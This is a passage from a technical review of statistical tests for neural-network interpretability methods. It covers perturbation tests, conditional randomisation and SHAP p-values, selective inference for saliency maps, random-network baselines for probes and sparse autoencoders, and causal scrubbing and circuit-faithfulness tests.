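The formula assumes that the whole window lies inside the range. If the output starts to move just before t = 0.05, half the window lies outside, and each draw succeeds with probability 0.2. Five draws then give a sensitivity of 67%, and it takes 11 to exceed 90%. Using 11 draws is safer because sensitivity is a worst-case guarantee.

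Someone who does not know L can still trust a rejection, because the output moved. But if the output never moves, the draws may all have missed a narrow spike. The improvement comes from the queries, since knowing L would not help a user who has only SHAP values. Bilodeau and colleagues note that their impossibility theorem still holds for Lipschitz models.

A null of exactly zero change is also very strict. If the network gives the input feature even a tiny weight, the test may reject because of a change that nobody cares about. We can instead make the null "the change is at most 0.005" and reject only when a change exceeds 0.005. The window is then half as wide, and the number of draws rises from 11 to 22.

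### Several input features at once

A watermark on an X-ray covers many pixels, and a model might respond only when several of them change together, which testing one pixel at a time could miss. Bilodeau and colleagues give an example with ten pixels and the same values of L, ε and δ as above, where L now limits the change in output per unit of the largest change in any pixel. A random draw has to land in the window for all ten pixels, which has probability 0.4^10, or about 1 in 9,500. They say that roughly 20,000 evaluations give perfect specificity and over 90% sensitivity, but their formula gives a sensitivity of about 88% for 20,000 evaluations, and reaching 90% takes about 22,000.

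Edges matter far more in ten dimensions. If the output moves only in one corner of the range, the probability of a hit falls to 0.2^10, about 1 in 10 million. A regular grid does better here, because it can place a point in every possible window:

| Evaluations needed | One input feature | Ten input features |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws, effect away from the edges, 90% sensitivity | 5 | about 22,000 |
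| Random draws, effect in a corner, 90% sensitivity | 11 | about 22.5 million |
| Regular grid, effect anywhere, 100% sensitivity | 3 | 59,049 |

Each extra pixel triples the number of evaluations the grid needs, and multiplies the number needed with random draws by 2.5 even when the effect is away from the edges. With twenty pixels, random draws would need about 210 million evaluations. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the number grows exponentially however the queries are chosen, even if the method adapts to earlier outputs and reads the model's gradients. In the ten-pixel example, their bound implies that any method with perfect specificity and 90% sensitivity needs at least 922 evaluations. So many are needed because the model could be flat except for one small bump, which the user has to search for.

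The hospital-tag test on X-rays required no such search because it specified a single change, pasting the tag. Real models may also have enough structure to shorten the search. Some faster perturbation methods exploit this structure, but Bilodeau and colleagues point out that nobody has established which tasks these methods provably work for.

### Replacing an input feature with a plausible value

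Moving pixels or incomes by arbitrary amounts can create inputs that never occur in practice. Instead, we can replace an input feature with values that it could plausibly have had, given the others. The idea comes from the conditional randomisation test, which Emmanuel Candès and colleagues published in 2018 to answer a question about data rather than models. For example, a geneticist may want to know whether a gene's activity carries any information about a disease beyond what the other genes already provide. The null hypothesis is that it carries none. The test has four steps:

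1. Calculate a statistic that measures how closely the gene and the disease go together in the real data.
2. Replace each patient's value for the gene with a random draw from its distribution given that patient's other genes, without looking at who has the disease.
3. Recalculate the statistic, and repeat the replacement K times in all.
4. Count the replacement statistics that are at least as large as the real one, add one, and divide by K + 1. The result is the p-value.

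If the null is true, the real values and the replacements are interchangeable, so the real statistic is equally likely to have any rank among the K + 1 statistics. The p-value is therefore at or below 0.05 at most 5% of the time. The geneticist needs no assumptions about how the disease depends on the genes, but must know how each gene depends on the others. As Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues note in *SHAP-XRT* (2022), this approach suits fields such as genomics, where unlabelled data may be plentiful.

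We cannot just put a model's output in place of the disease. Burns and colleagues explain that a neural network's output is a fixed function of all its inputs, so almost any change to an input feature alters it slightly. The null of "no further information" is therefore always false. In their Interpretability Randomization Test, the researcher takes one input, replaces one group of its features K times, and runs the model each time. The null is that the output on the real input looks like a typical output after replacement. If 2 of 99 replacements give an output at least as high as the real one, the p-value is 3/100.

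This null is about whether an input feature's current value is surprising, and a model can rely heavily on a feature whose value is ordinary. Suppose a bank's model depends mainly on income, and an applicant earns about what their job and address would suggest. The replacement incomes will be close to the real one, so the test will probably not reject the null. That failure to reject is no evidence that the model ignores income.

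Testing every word or image patch produces many p-values, so Burns and colleagues use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among all discoveries. With N tests and a target rate α, the researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at most α times its rank divided by N, and rejects the null hypothesis for that p-value and every smaller one. This keeps the false discovery rate at or below α if the tests are independent or positively dependent in certain ways.

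Drawing thousands of replacements per word from a large generative model takes too much computation, so Burns and colleagues also propose the One-Shot Feature Test, which makes a single replacement and records how much the output falls. Under the null, a fall is as likely as a rise of the same size, so the number of large rises estimates how many of the large falls are due to chance. If 30 patches show a fall above some threshold and 5 show a rise above it, the estimated false discovery rate is (1 + 5)/30, or 20%. This rule comes from knockoffs, a related method for selecting variables. The strict guarantee requires independent tests, and tests on neighbouring patches of an image are not independent.

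### How well the replacement tests worked

Burns and colleagues first used artificial data for which they knew the right answers. Each input feature had a 30% chance of coming from an "interesting" distribution centred on 4, and otherwise came from the distribution that also supplied the replacements. One model added up weights for pairs of input features when both exceeded a threshold. The other was a neural network trained to sum the absolute values of its 25 inputs. With a target false discovery rate of 20%, the one-sided tests gave these results:

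| Inputs | Model | Randomization test: false discoveries | Randomization test: power | One-shot test: false discoveries | One-shot test: power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Threshold | 0.2% | 39% | 0.6% | 84% |
| Independent | Neural network | 14% | 98% | 21% | 96% |
| Correlated | Threshold | 0% | 0% | 7% | 2.5% |
| Correlated | Neural network | 13% | 72% | 14% | 61% |

The false discovery rate stayed below the target except in one case, where it was 21%. Power varied much more, and both tests had low power on the threshold model with correlated inputs. The number of replacements may partly explain the randomization test's low power on this model. With 100 replacements, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, so with 100 input features and a 20% target, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure must reject at least five nulls or none.

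Burns and colleagues also compared their tests with LIME, SHAP and four other methods, giving those methods the advantage of the best possible cut-off at each false discovery rate. Their own tests had higher power in most settings and were competitive in the rest. But the comparison judged every method by their own definition of importance, which counted only features drawn from the interesting distribution, even though the neural network used all 25 input features on every input. A method that correctly reported that the network used the other features would therefore have scored worse.

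They then applied the one-shot test to Inception v3, an image classifier, using an inpainting model to fill in each removed patch with plausible background. On 50 photographs, the test selected 72 of 222 hand-drawn patches. In a picture of two impala, LIME highlighted the one on the left, but removing that animal barely affected the classifier's confidence. Removing the one on the right, which the one-shot test had selected, reduced it sharply. On 1,000 film reviews, the test selected about 4% of 95,518 words and word fragments as important to a BERT sentiment classifier, including "terrible" and "pleased". There is no independent record of which patches or words these models used, so the experiments on real data do not measure error rates.

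### When the replacements are unrealistic

The main objection to these tests is that their guarantees depend on a good model of the inputs. For a photograph of an airship used by Burns and colleagues, the classifier gave the correct label a probability of 0.97. Replacing the airship reduced this to 0.05. Replacing an arbitrary patch of sky reduced it to 0.81, and the test selected that patch as important too. The inpainting model had filled the patch with something that did not look like sky.

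In a sense this was not a false positive, because the null concerned the replacements that the inpainting model produces, and the output did differ from the outputs for those replacements. But the user wanted to know whether the sky mattered, and the test measured the effect of a strange object in the sky. A p-value can therefore be valid for the null as stated and still mislead. Burns and colleagues suggest using a separate model to filter out unrealistic replacements, and note that users can at least look at them. They also found that moving the patches by a single pixel changed some of the results. The average overlap between the selected sets was 0.75, measured as the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in either.

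Simpler replacement schemes have the same problem. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, note that permutation importance, which shuffles one column of a table, produces unlikely rows on which the model may predict badly.

Perfectly realistic replacements can hide a dependence. In the table with two identical income columns, the model reads only the first. Given the second column, the only plausible value for the first is the one it already has, so every replacement leaves the output unchanged. The test can never reject, although the model may depend entirely on that column. To detect the dependence, the researcher would have to replace both columns together, and the conclusion would then apply only to the pair.

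The right replacements depend on the claim. A doctor who wants to know why the model flagged a real patient needs realistic replacements. An auditor who wants to know which column the code reads should vary the columns independently, even if no real applicant has two different incomes. The random perturbations of Bilodeau and colleagues do not require a model of the inputs, because the user specifies the range directly.

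### Shapley values as bounds on p-values

Teneggi and colleagues use the same kind of replacement to give SHAP values a statistical meaning. For a model with outputs between 0 and 1, they choose an input feature j and a set C of other features. They fix the features in C at their real values and draw all the rest, including j, from their distribution given C. The null hypothesis is that also fixing j at its real value does not change the output's distribution. To test it, the researcher compares one output with C and j fixed against K outputs with only C fixed, and computes the p-value as before. If C contains every feature except j, this is the randomization test of Burns and colleagues.

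Let γ be the average rise in the output from fixing j. The SHAP value of j is a weighted average of γ over all the sets C. A single draw cannot raise the output by more than 1, so an average rise of γ is possible only if the output rises in at least a share γ of the draws. It follows that, for large K,

average p-value ≤ 1 − γ

If γ is negative, a similar argument shows that the average p-value is at least γ². At the 0.05 level, we can therefore expect to reject the null if γ is above 0.95, but not if it is below −0.22. For values in between, we cannot tell from γ alone whether to expect a rejection. These bounds apply to the average p-value over repeated draws, which is weaker than a guarantee about how often the test rejects.

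For the SHAP value itself, Teneggi and colleagues combine the tests for all the sets C. The null is that fixing j never makes a difference, whatever else is fixed. Twice the weighted average of the separate p-values is a valid p-value for this null, and for large K the average of this combined p-value is at most 2(1 − φ), where φ is the SHAP value. By this bound, we can expect a rejection at the 0.05 level only if the SHAP value is at least 0.975. The SHAP values for such a model add up to at most 1, so at most one input feature can reach this level unless some values are strongly negative.

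They illustrate the limitation with a classifier that looks for trophozoites, an infectious type of cell, in images of blood smears. They divided each image into quadrants and treated each quadrant as one input feature. In an image with a single infected cell, its quadrant had a SHAP value of about 1 and all eight of its tests gave p-values near zero. In another image two quadrants contained infected cells and each scored about 0.5. For one of these, the tests rejected whenever the other infected quadrant was hidden, so the combined null was clearly false. But the bound from a SHAP value of 0.5 is 2(1 − 0.5) = 1, which is no evidence at all. (In this experiment they masked quadrants with an average over the training images instead of drawing from the conditional distribution that their theory requires.)

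The result recovers little of what the impossibility theorem rules out. It applies to observational SHAP, which the theorem does not cover, and its null hypothesis concerns replacing whole feature values rather than making small changes near the input. Even with a SHAP value of 1, a loan applicant could not tell whether to raise or lower that feature.

Rejecting the null also does not show that the model uses the input feature. Teneggi and colleagues' test, like observational SHAP, can find an income column important even if the model does not use it, because fixing that column also determines the value of the column the model does use. Burns and colleagues' test can miss a column that the model uses. Finding out which column the model uses requires changing the columns separately.

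In practice, this means a researcher can run the separate tests directly, as in the second blood smear, and learn more from them than from the SHAP value that summarises them. There are only eight sets C for each of four quadrants, but 524,288 for each of 20 input features.

### Testing a region that the model picked out

The tests so far assume that the researcher chose the input features before looking at the data. But researchers often use a heat map, or saliency map, to choose them. Testing the highlighted region on the same image then raises the false-positive rate, because the map may have highlighted that region by chance.

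Suppose an image contains 100 pixels of pure noise, each drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. A pixel chosen in advance has a 5% chance of exceeding 1.645, but the brightest pixel has a 99.4% chance. Someone who picks out the brightest pixel and tests it as if they had chosen it in advance will almost always report a signal that is not there.

Selective inference corrects this by comparing the result only with cases in which the same selection would have occurred. Suppose the brightest pixel has a value of 2.6 and the next brightest 2.4. The naive p-value is the probability that a standard normal draw exceeds 2.6, about 0.005. But the pixel was selected because its value exceeded 2.4, so it should be compared only with draws above 2.4. Of these, 57% also exceed 2.6, so the selective p-value is 0.57. Had the brightest pixel been 4.0 instead, the selective p-value would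 be 0.004, so a strong signal is still detectable after the correction.

In *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region*, Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi (2023) applied this to CAM, a method that produces saliency maps for image classifiers. They treat a brain scan as an unknown signal plus normally distributed noise of known size, and compare the scan with one of a healthy brain. The null hypothesis is that the average signal in the highlighted region is the same in both scans. The p-value takes into account only scans for which CAM would have highlighted exactly the same region.

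Two steps make it feasible to find those scans, even for a deep network. The first is to hold fixed everything about the pair of scans except the difference in the region's average brightness, so the possible scans lie along a single line. The second relies on the fact that many networks consist of piecewise linear operations, which makes the saliency of each pixel piecewise linear along that line. A program can move from one piece to the next and record the stretches where the highlighted region stays the same. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one, given that the difference falls in one of those stretches.

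On images of pure noise, the naive test gave false positives more than the intended 5% of the time, while the selective test did not. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of hypotheses, also stayed within that rate but had the least power of the valid methods. An image with 64 pixels has 2^64 possible regions, so the correction would require a p-value below about 3 in 10^21. On a real brain scan without a tumour, the naive p-value was 0.00 and the selective p-value was 0.43. On a scan with a tumour, both were 0.00.

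Miwa and colleagues also criticise Burns and colleagues for testing image patches that a person or an object detector had chosen after seeing the image. The criticism seems fair, because if someone draws a box around the most striking object in a photograph, the contents of the box are no longer interchangeable with a random fill-in, and the p-value will tend to be too small.

But Miwa and colleagues' own null hypothesis is about the scan, not the network. A small p-value means that the highlighted region really differs from the healthy scan. It does not show that the network used the region for its prediction, and a network could rely on a region that looks normal. The test controls false positives for the claim that the region differs, which is useful to a radiologist but does not replace changing the region and running the network again. The p-value is also only as reliable as the noise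 model, which assumes that the noise in neighbouring pixels is independent.

Later work uses other nulls and other kinds of network. *Bounded P-values in Parametric Programming-based Selective Inference* (2023) tests the null that the average pixel value is the same inside and outside the highlighted region, so it doesn't need a healthy scan. *Statistical Test for Attention Map in Vision Transformer* (2024) covers attention maps, which show how much weight a transformer gives to each part of an image. *si4onnx* (2025) is a Python package for selective inference on deep learning models. *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference* (2025) conditions on the selected part of a graph, which is a set of linked items such as the atoms in a molecule.

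### Is the order of the scores stable?

Selective inference also helps with a more modest question about attribution scores. Exact SHAP values require the model's average output for every subset of the input features, so software usually estimates them from a random sample of subsets. Two runs on the same model and input can therefore produce different lists of the five most important features. Goldwasser and Hooker test whether the order in such a list would stay the same with unlimited sampling.

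Suppose the leading input feature has an estimated score of 0.30, the next has 0.20, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.04. The null hypothesis is that the leading feature does not really have the highest score. An ordinary one-sided test of whether the first score exceeds the second gives a p-value of 0.039, but it ignores that we picked the leading feature after seeing the estimates. Conditioning on that selection doubles the p-value to 0.077, so the lead is not significant at the 0.05 level. With four times as many samples, the standard errors would halve, and the same gap would give a conditional p-value of 0.0004.

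To check a whole ranking, the researcher tests the top-ranked input feature against all the others, then the second against everything below it, and so on until a test fails to reject. With probability at least 1 − α, all the ranks verified before that point are correct. A second procedure checks whether the top K features are the right ones, in any order, for a K chosen in advance. An earlier method by Neuhof and Benjamini corrected for every pair of features, which greatly reduces power when there are many features.

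Repeatedly testing the ranking and sampling until it becomes significant makes a low p-value more likely to occur by chance. Goldwasser and Hooker therefore provide a version based on Abraham Wald's 1945 sequential probability ratio test, which remains valid when the user stops early. Their procedures assume that the estimates are independent, unbiased and normally distributed with known variances. KernelSHAP breaks the independence assumption because it uses the same samples for several scores, but in their experiments the procedures still kept to the stated error rate.

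A verified ranking correctly orders features by their exact SHAP values in one trained model. Retraining the model can change that ranking, as it did for most of the datasets in *The Attribution Impossibility*, and more sampling cannot prevent this.

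## Would the method find the same thing in a random network?

The tests so far change only the input. A researcher can also keep the inputs, replace the network's trained weights with random numbers, and run the same method again. If the method finds just as much in the random network, the original finding is not evidence of anything the trained network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a similar result in neuroscience, where a brain scan appeared to show activity in a dead salmon.

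### The salmon in the scanner

Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner. They showed it photographs of people in social situations, with rests in between, and asked it what each person was feeling. The scan recorded a signal related to blood oxygen in each of 8,064 voxels, or small blocks of space. For each voxel, standard software tested the null hypothesis that the signal was the same during the photographs as during the rests. It rejected the null at p < 0.001 in 16 voxels, including a cluster inside the brain cavity.

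We should expect about eight false positives in 8,064 tests of true nulls at the 0.001 level. Bennett and colleagues used a common safeguard, ignoring any group of fewer than three voxels, but false positives tend to appear together because neighbouring voxels share noise. When they controlled either the false discovery rate or the probability of any false positive, no voxels remained, even at a lenient level of 0.25. Every major software package already included such corrections. Yet about a quarter of the 260 relevant studies that *NeuroImage* published in 2008 did not use one, according to Bennett and colleagues' later journal article of the same title.

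*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the salmon's voxels as predictive of social emotions, but the test compared brain activity while photographs were shown with activity at rest. Even in a living person, it would not have shown a response to emotion specifically.

Correcting for the number of tests solved the salmon's problem because the apparent signal was noise. The same correction does not work for a neural network with random weights, because its activations depend on the input and carry real information about it. Detecting this information is not a statistical error, and more data would only make the p-value smaller. The researcher instead has to change the null hypothesis from "there is nothing here" to "there is no more here than in an untrained network".

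### Saliency maps without trained weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, made this comparison for methods that highlight the pixels behind an image classifier's decision. They replaced the weights of a trained Inception v3 with random numbers in 17 stages, from the output back to the input. After each stage they recomputed the maps and measured how closely they resembled the originals, for instance by the rank correlation between the pixels' scores.

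Maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer, changed a great deal. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces gradients back through the network, gave almost the same map even when no trained weights remained. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced very similar pictures.

Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation, and the size of the scores stayed correlated with the originals. But when their signs were included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. The outline remains because the formula multiplies an average gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel therefore scores zero in every network, trained or not.

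Adebayo and colleagues also retrained networks on images with shuffled labels, until each network had memorised more than 95% of the labels. These networks had learned nothing about how digits relate to their correct labels, yet Guided Backpropagation still marked most of the digit as relevant.

These checks have no stated error rate, because nobody set a limit in advance on how similar two maps could be. Even a method that returned fresh noise each time would pass. Whether a method fails can also depend on the images. If a photograph contains a single bird, an accurate map and an edge detector will both outline the bird. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, where only one determined the correct label. Guided Backpropagation passed on these images because it highlighted that object in trained networks and gave visibly different maps for random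 ones.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders on random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* traces the same problem in probes back to work by Conneau and colleagues in 2018 and by Hewitt and Manning in 2019. Their probes recovered information with surprisingly high accuracy from randomised embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a network. This is possible because, if each word has its own embedding, even a random one, a probe can learn which embeddings go with which label.

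Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found something similar for sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained autoencoders on several versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model
- the model before any training
- a model with every weight matrix replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
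- the same, but with the trained embeddings left in place
- a control, in which the trained model received a fresh random vector each time a word appeared

Heap and colleagues then sampled 100 latents from each autoencoder. Another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote an explanation of each latent from passages that activated it. They then gave the same model passages with certain words marked, and it used the explanation to judge whether the latent was active on the marked words. They scored these judgements by the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement.

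For the largest model, the curves for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control was near chance even though it kept all the trained weights above the embeddings. This suggests that the score depends mainly on each word having a consistent vector. In the smallest models, the randomised versions did worse than the trained ones.

The latents did differ between the trained and randomised models. On the untrained model, one latent responded to "trainers" and another to "papers", and both are easy to explain. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different words. The spread increased from layer to layer in the trained model but stayed low in the randomised ones. Some of the trained model's latents responded to many different words and still had accurate explanations. The average explanation score doesn't show this difference, because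 a latent that responds to a single word can score as high as one that responds to a theme.

Even on a trained network, a latent with a plausible explanation may not reappear in another autoencoder. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, changing only the random seed. On average, a latent from one autoencoder had a close match in about 75% of the others. The latents that recurred in nearly every run accounted for most of the reconstruction of the activations. Those that recurred in almost none mostly responded to surface details, such as word fragments and punctuation.

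Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, also kept the trained network but randomised parts of the autoencoder. In two versions, they set random values and fixed them for either the encoder, which determines when each latent is active, or the decoder, which gives each latent a direction. In a third, they let the decoder's directions move only a limited distance from random starting points. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for explanations, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 for predicting concepts from a few latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted edits to the model's knowledge.

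This comparison tests whether the autoencoder needed to learn its latents, not whether the network learned anything. The version with limited movement is also not fully random, because each direction only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, which left up to 36% of its squared length free to change. Nor does the near-equality hold on every task. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on controlling how a model picks the right name to complete a sentence, in which a restricted autoencoder used as a baseline did markedly worse than trained ones.

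### A p-value from random networks

None of these comparisons gives a false-positive rate. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues posted in December 2025 and have since revised, supplies one with the p-value introduced earlier. The researcher runs the whole method on the trained network and on B random ones, and computes

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

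Under the null, the trained network's score is equally likely to have any rank among the B + 1 scores, as in the conditional randomisation test. With B = 100, p is at most 0.05 only if the trained network ranks in the top five of 101, which happens by chance 5/101, or 4.95%, of the time.

The added 1 counts the trained network as one of the draws. Without it, the p-value would be the share of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one. With 20 random networks, a trained network that scored below only one of them would have a p-value of 1/20 and count as significant at the 5% level. Under the null, it has a 2/21 chance of ranking at least that high, so the false-positive rate would be 9.5% instead of 5%. A trained network that scored above all 20 would have a p-value of zero and pass any threshold, even though a score that high has a 1/21 chance of occurring under the null.

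"The whole method" has to include any choices the researcher made. If they tried twelve layers of the trained network and reported the best, they must also take the best of twelve layers from each random network.

### Three tests on probes

The paper applies the test to three probing tasks. For sentiment, Méloux and colleagues averaged BERT's activations over each of 1,000 film-review sentences and trained a linear probe on every layer. The probes beat guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish any layer's result from those of 100 random networks. A likely reason is that sentiment depends heavily on which words a review contains. Even a random network gives "terrible" its own vector, and averaging over the sentence preserves a trace of it.

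The probes found information about sentiment in the activations of both the trained BERT and the random networks. The test therefore removes the reason for crediting that information to training, but it does not show that training added nothing, because the trained network's advantage grew towards the later layers. A larger sample, or a probe that did not average over the words, might detect a difference that this test missed.

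The second task was to label each word in 500 sentences with its part of speech, such as noun or verb. Only BERT's middle layers scored significantly higher than the random networks, and by much less than they beat the simple strategy of always choosing the most common label. So training made parts of speech easier to read from the middle layers, but this doesn't show that BERT uses them. Ravichander and colleagues showed in 2021 that a probe can also extract properties that a network carries along from its embeddings and never uses.

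In the third task, a linear probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations on their names. The score was R², the share of the variation in the coordinates explained by the predictions. This time the random networks kept the trained embeddings, and only the transformer blocks, which process the embeddings, had random weights.

The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 by the last layer of random blocks. The trained network's final layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the random networks, and Méloux and colleagues conclude that the model learns to encode more spatial information than the embeddings contain.

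The comparison with random blocks is not enough to support that conclusion. If the trained blocks passed the embeddings on unchanged, R² would stay at 0.45, which is above 0.38, so the network would pass the test without having computed anything about geography. A lead of 25 standard deviations can also be small. If the random networks' R² values had a standard deviation of 0.002, that lead would put the trained network at 0.43, below its own embeddings. To show that the blocks add something, we would also have to compare the final layers with 0.45. Even if their R² were higher, we would know only that coordinates had become easier to read from the activations, which many different computations could cause.

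### How many random networks are enough?

With B random networks, the smallest p-value the test can give is 1/(B + 1), however much better the trained network scores. For B = 100, this is 0.0099. BERT-base has 12 layers, so a Bonferroni correction for testing all of them requires a p-value of at most 0.05/12, or about 0.0042. No layer can reach that with fewer than 239 random networks, since 0.05/12 equals 1/240.

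The part-of-speech result therefore could not pass a Bonferroni correction, whatever the scores were. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict. With 12 tests and a 5% target, it compares the third-smallest p-value with 0.05 × 3/12 = 0.0125, so three layers that each beat all 100 random networks would pass together. A researcher who wants to limit the chance of any false positive can instead compare each trained layer with each random network's highest score at any layer. This needs only 20 random networks, but a layer with naturally low scores has little chance of passing.

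Testing a probe on more random networks takes little computation, because the researcher only has to draw new weights, run the inputs and fit another small classifier. Sparse autoencoders take far more. Each one that Korznikov and colleagues trained took about 12 hours on a high-end graphics processor. At that rate, training one on each of 20 random networks would take ten days on one processor, and 239 networks would take about four months.

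This may be why recent studies often make do with a single random draw. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), which looks for concepts directly in a language model's activations, includes one random version of each of three models:

| Model | Average score, trained | Average score, random |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.84 | 0.68 |

The differences are large and in the same direction in all three models. But with B = 1, the smallest possible p-value for any one model is 1/2, and a single draw can't show how much random networks vary.

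A single random draw can still rule something out. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to detect the changes that fine-tuning makes to a language model, then repeated the analysis with one random set of directions in place of the trained autoencoder's. The effect was just as clear, at 16.4 standard deviations from the noise level with the random directions and 15.9 with the trained ones. The paper concludes only that the detection does not require the trained autoencoder. Establishing that it would work with any random set would take many more draws.

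### Choosing what to randomise

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several alternatives to randomising the whole network. Each tests something different, so a finding can pass one test and fail another.

| Comparison | Question | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| All weights random | Did training raise the score? | Does not separate the embeddings' contribution from that of later layers |
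| Blocks random, embeddings kept | Do the trained blocks score higher than random ones? | Blocks that do nothing can pass |
| One block random | Does the score depend on what this block learned? | Other parts of the network may carry the same information |
| Activations rotated at random | Does the finding depend on these particular units? | Cannot test a claim about what a linear probe can read |
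| Labels shuffled | Is there any relation between the activations and the labels? | A random network can pass too |
| Partly trained checkpoint | Did later training raise the score? | Checkpoints from one training run are not independent draws |

The shuffled-label test is the closest to the one in the salmon study. It would catch a probe that had only fitted noise, but probes on a random BERT would pass it because they predict better than chance. Shuffling a probe's labels also differs from the 2018 test by Adebayo and colleagues, who shuffled the labels and then retrained the whole classifier. Their test keeps the effects of training and removes only the true relation between images and labels.

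A random rotation mixes the units of a layer while preserving all the distances and angles between activations. It suits a claim such as "this unit responds to French text", since it shows whether arbitrary directions respond equally well. The comparison is useless for an ordinary linear probe, because the probe can use any direction. It scores the same after every rotation, so the p-value is always 1.

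Even "all weights random" can mean different things. In Heap and colleagues' experiments, models whose random weights had the same mean and variance as the trained weights resembled the trained model more closely than the untrained model did. They suggest this is because training changes the size of the weights, which affects how activations grow from layer to layer. A test against newly initialised networks could therefore reject the null because of weight size alone, and matching the variance removes much of that difference.

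The score also has to mean the same thing in both networks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes a benchmark in which autoencoders on a random model outscored those on a trained one. The benchmark measured how much removing a few latents reduced a probe's accuracy, relative to the probe's initial accuracy on that model. Probes on the random model started much lower, so the two scores were not comparable. Heap and colleagues had the same problem with a common measure of autoencoder quality, which is how well a language model still predicts text when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the model's activations. A random model predicts text badly with or without the replacement, so this score does not work in a test against random networks.

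## Does a proposed circuit explain the behaviour?

A proposed circuit is a claim about which parts of a trained network produce a particular behaviour. Comparing the network with random ones can show that training mattered, but not which parts are responsible. Researchers instead test the claim by interfering with the rest of the network and checking whether the behaviour survives. At NeurIPS 2024, Shi and colleagues presented five tests based on such experiments, with explicit null hypotheses. Redwood Research's earlier procedure, *Causal Scrubbing*, tested more detailed claims but had no stated error rate.

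### Causal scrubbing

Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published causal scrubbing in 2022. To use it, the researcher states which components matter and what each computes. Suppose a network takes three numbers and reports whether either of the first two is above 3. The proposed explanation is that component A checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines the two answers, and C does nothing useful. If this is right, A should treat (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) alike, because both begin with a number above 3. We can then replace A's activation on one input with its activation on the other without harming the output. C's activation can come from any input.

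Causal scrubbing makes all the replacements that the explanation permits in a single run, drawing the replacement inputs at random. The researcher then measures the loss, which is low when the network predicts well, and calculates

share recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) / (shuffled loss − original loss)

The shuffled loss comes from pairing the network's outputs with the correct answers to other, randomly chosen inputs. A share of 100% means the replacements did not raise the average loss.

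Chan and colleagues applied the method to a small transformer that classifies strings of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. They claimed that three attention heads pass the important information to the output. When they added an account of how two of these heads work, the explanation recovered 88% of the model's performance. Adding an account of the third head instead recovered 84%, and adding both recovered 72%. The score falls as the explanation becomes more specific because it then permits more replacements. They also studied induction, in which a language model that has seen "A B" earlier in the text predicts B after the next A. Their first explanation of how a two-layer model does this recovered 35% of the performance, and a version with more pathways recovered 86%.

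The method has no cut-off for rejecting an explanation, so it does not determine whether 72% or 86% is good enough. Nobody has calculated how often a false explanation would score above a given value. One author later commented that a score like 95% would have made them sympathetic to calling an explanation basically correct, but that they did not really know what the lower numbers meant.

A false explanation can even score 100%. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tested the method on artificial graphs with a known correct answer and found false positives due to cancellation. If the replacements lower the loss by 0.2 on half the inputs and raise it by 0.2 on the other half, the average loss stays the same even though the network's behaviour has changed on every input. Redwood Research gives the example of a network that applies a rule of thumb and has other components that suppress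 the rule where it does not apply. An explanation that ignores the suppressing components can look complete when tested on inputs where the rule applies.

### Five tests with explicit null hypotheses

Shi and colleagues leave out the claims about what each component computes. Their tests concern only which edges belong to the circuit, but every test has a null hypothesis and a significance level. These are the nulls at the settings they used:

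| Test | Null hypothesis | Statistic | Conclusion from rejecting the null |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the full model on between 40% and 60% of prompts | Distance of the observed share from 50% | The circuit and the model are not equivalent |
| Independence | With the circuit removed, the remaining network's scores are independent of the full model's | HSIC, a measure of dependence | The remaining network still has information relevant to the task |
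| Minimality, for one edge | In over 90% of comparisons, removing this edge changes the score more than removing a random extra edge | Share of comparisons in which it does | The circuit has an unnecessary edge |
| Sufficiency | The circuit is more faithful than a random circuit less than 90% of the time | Share of random circuits that it beats | It beats random circuits at least 90% of the time |
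| Partial necessity | Removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random circuit at most 90% of the time | Share of random circuits that do less damage | It does more damage at least 90% of the time |

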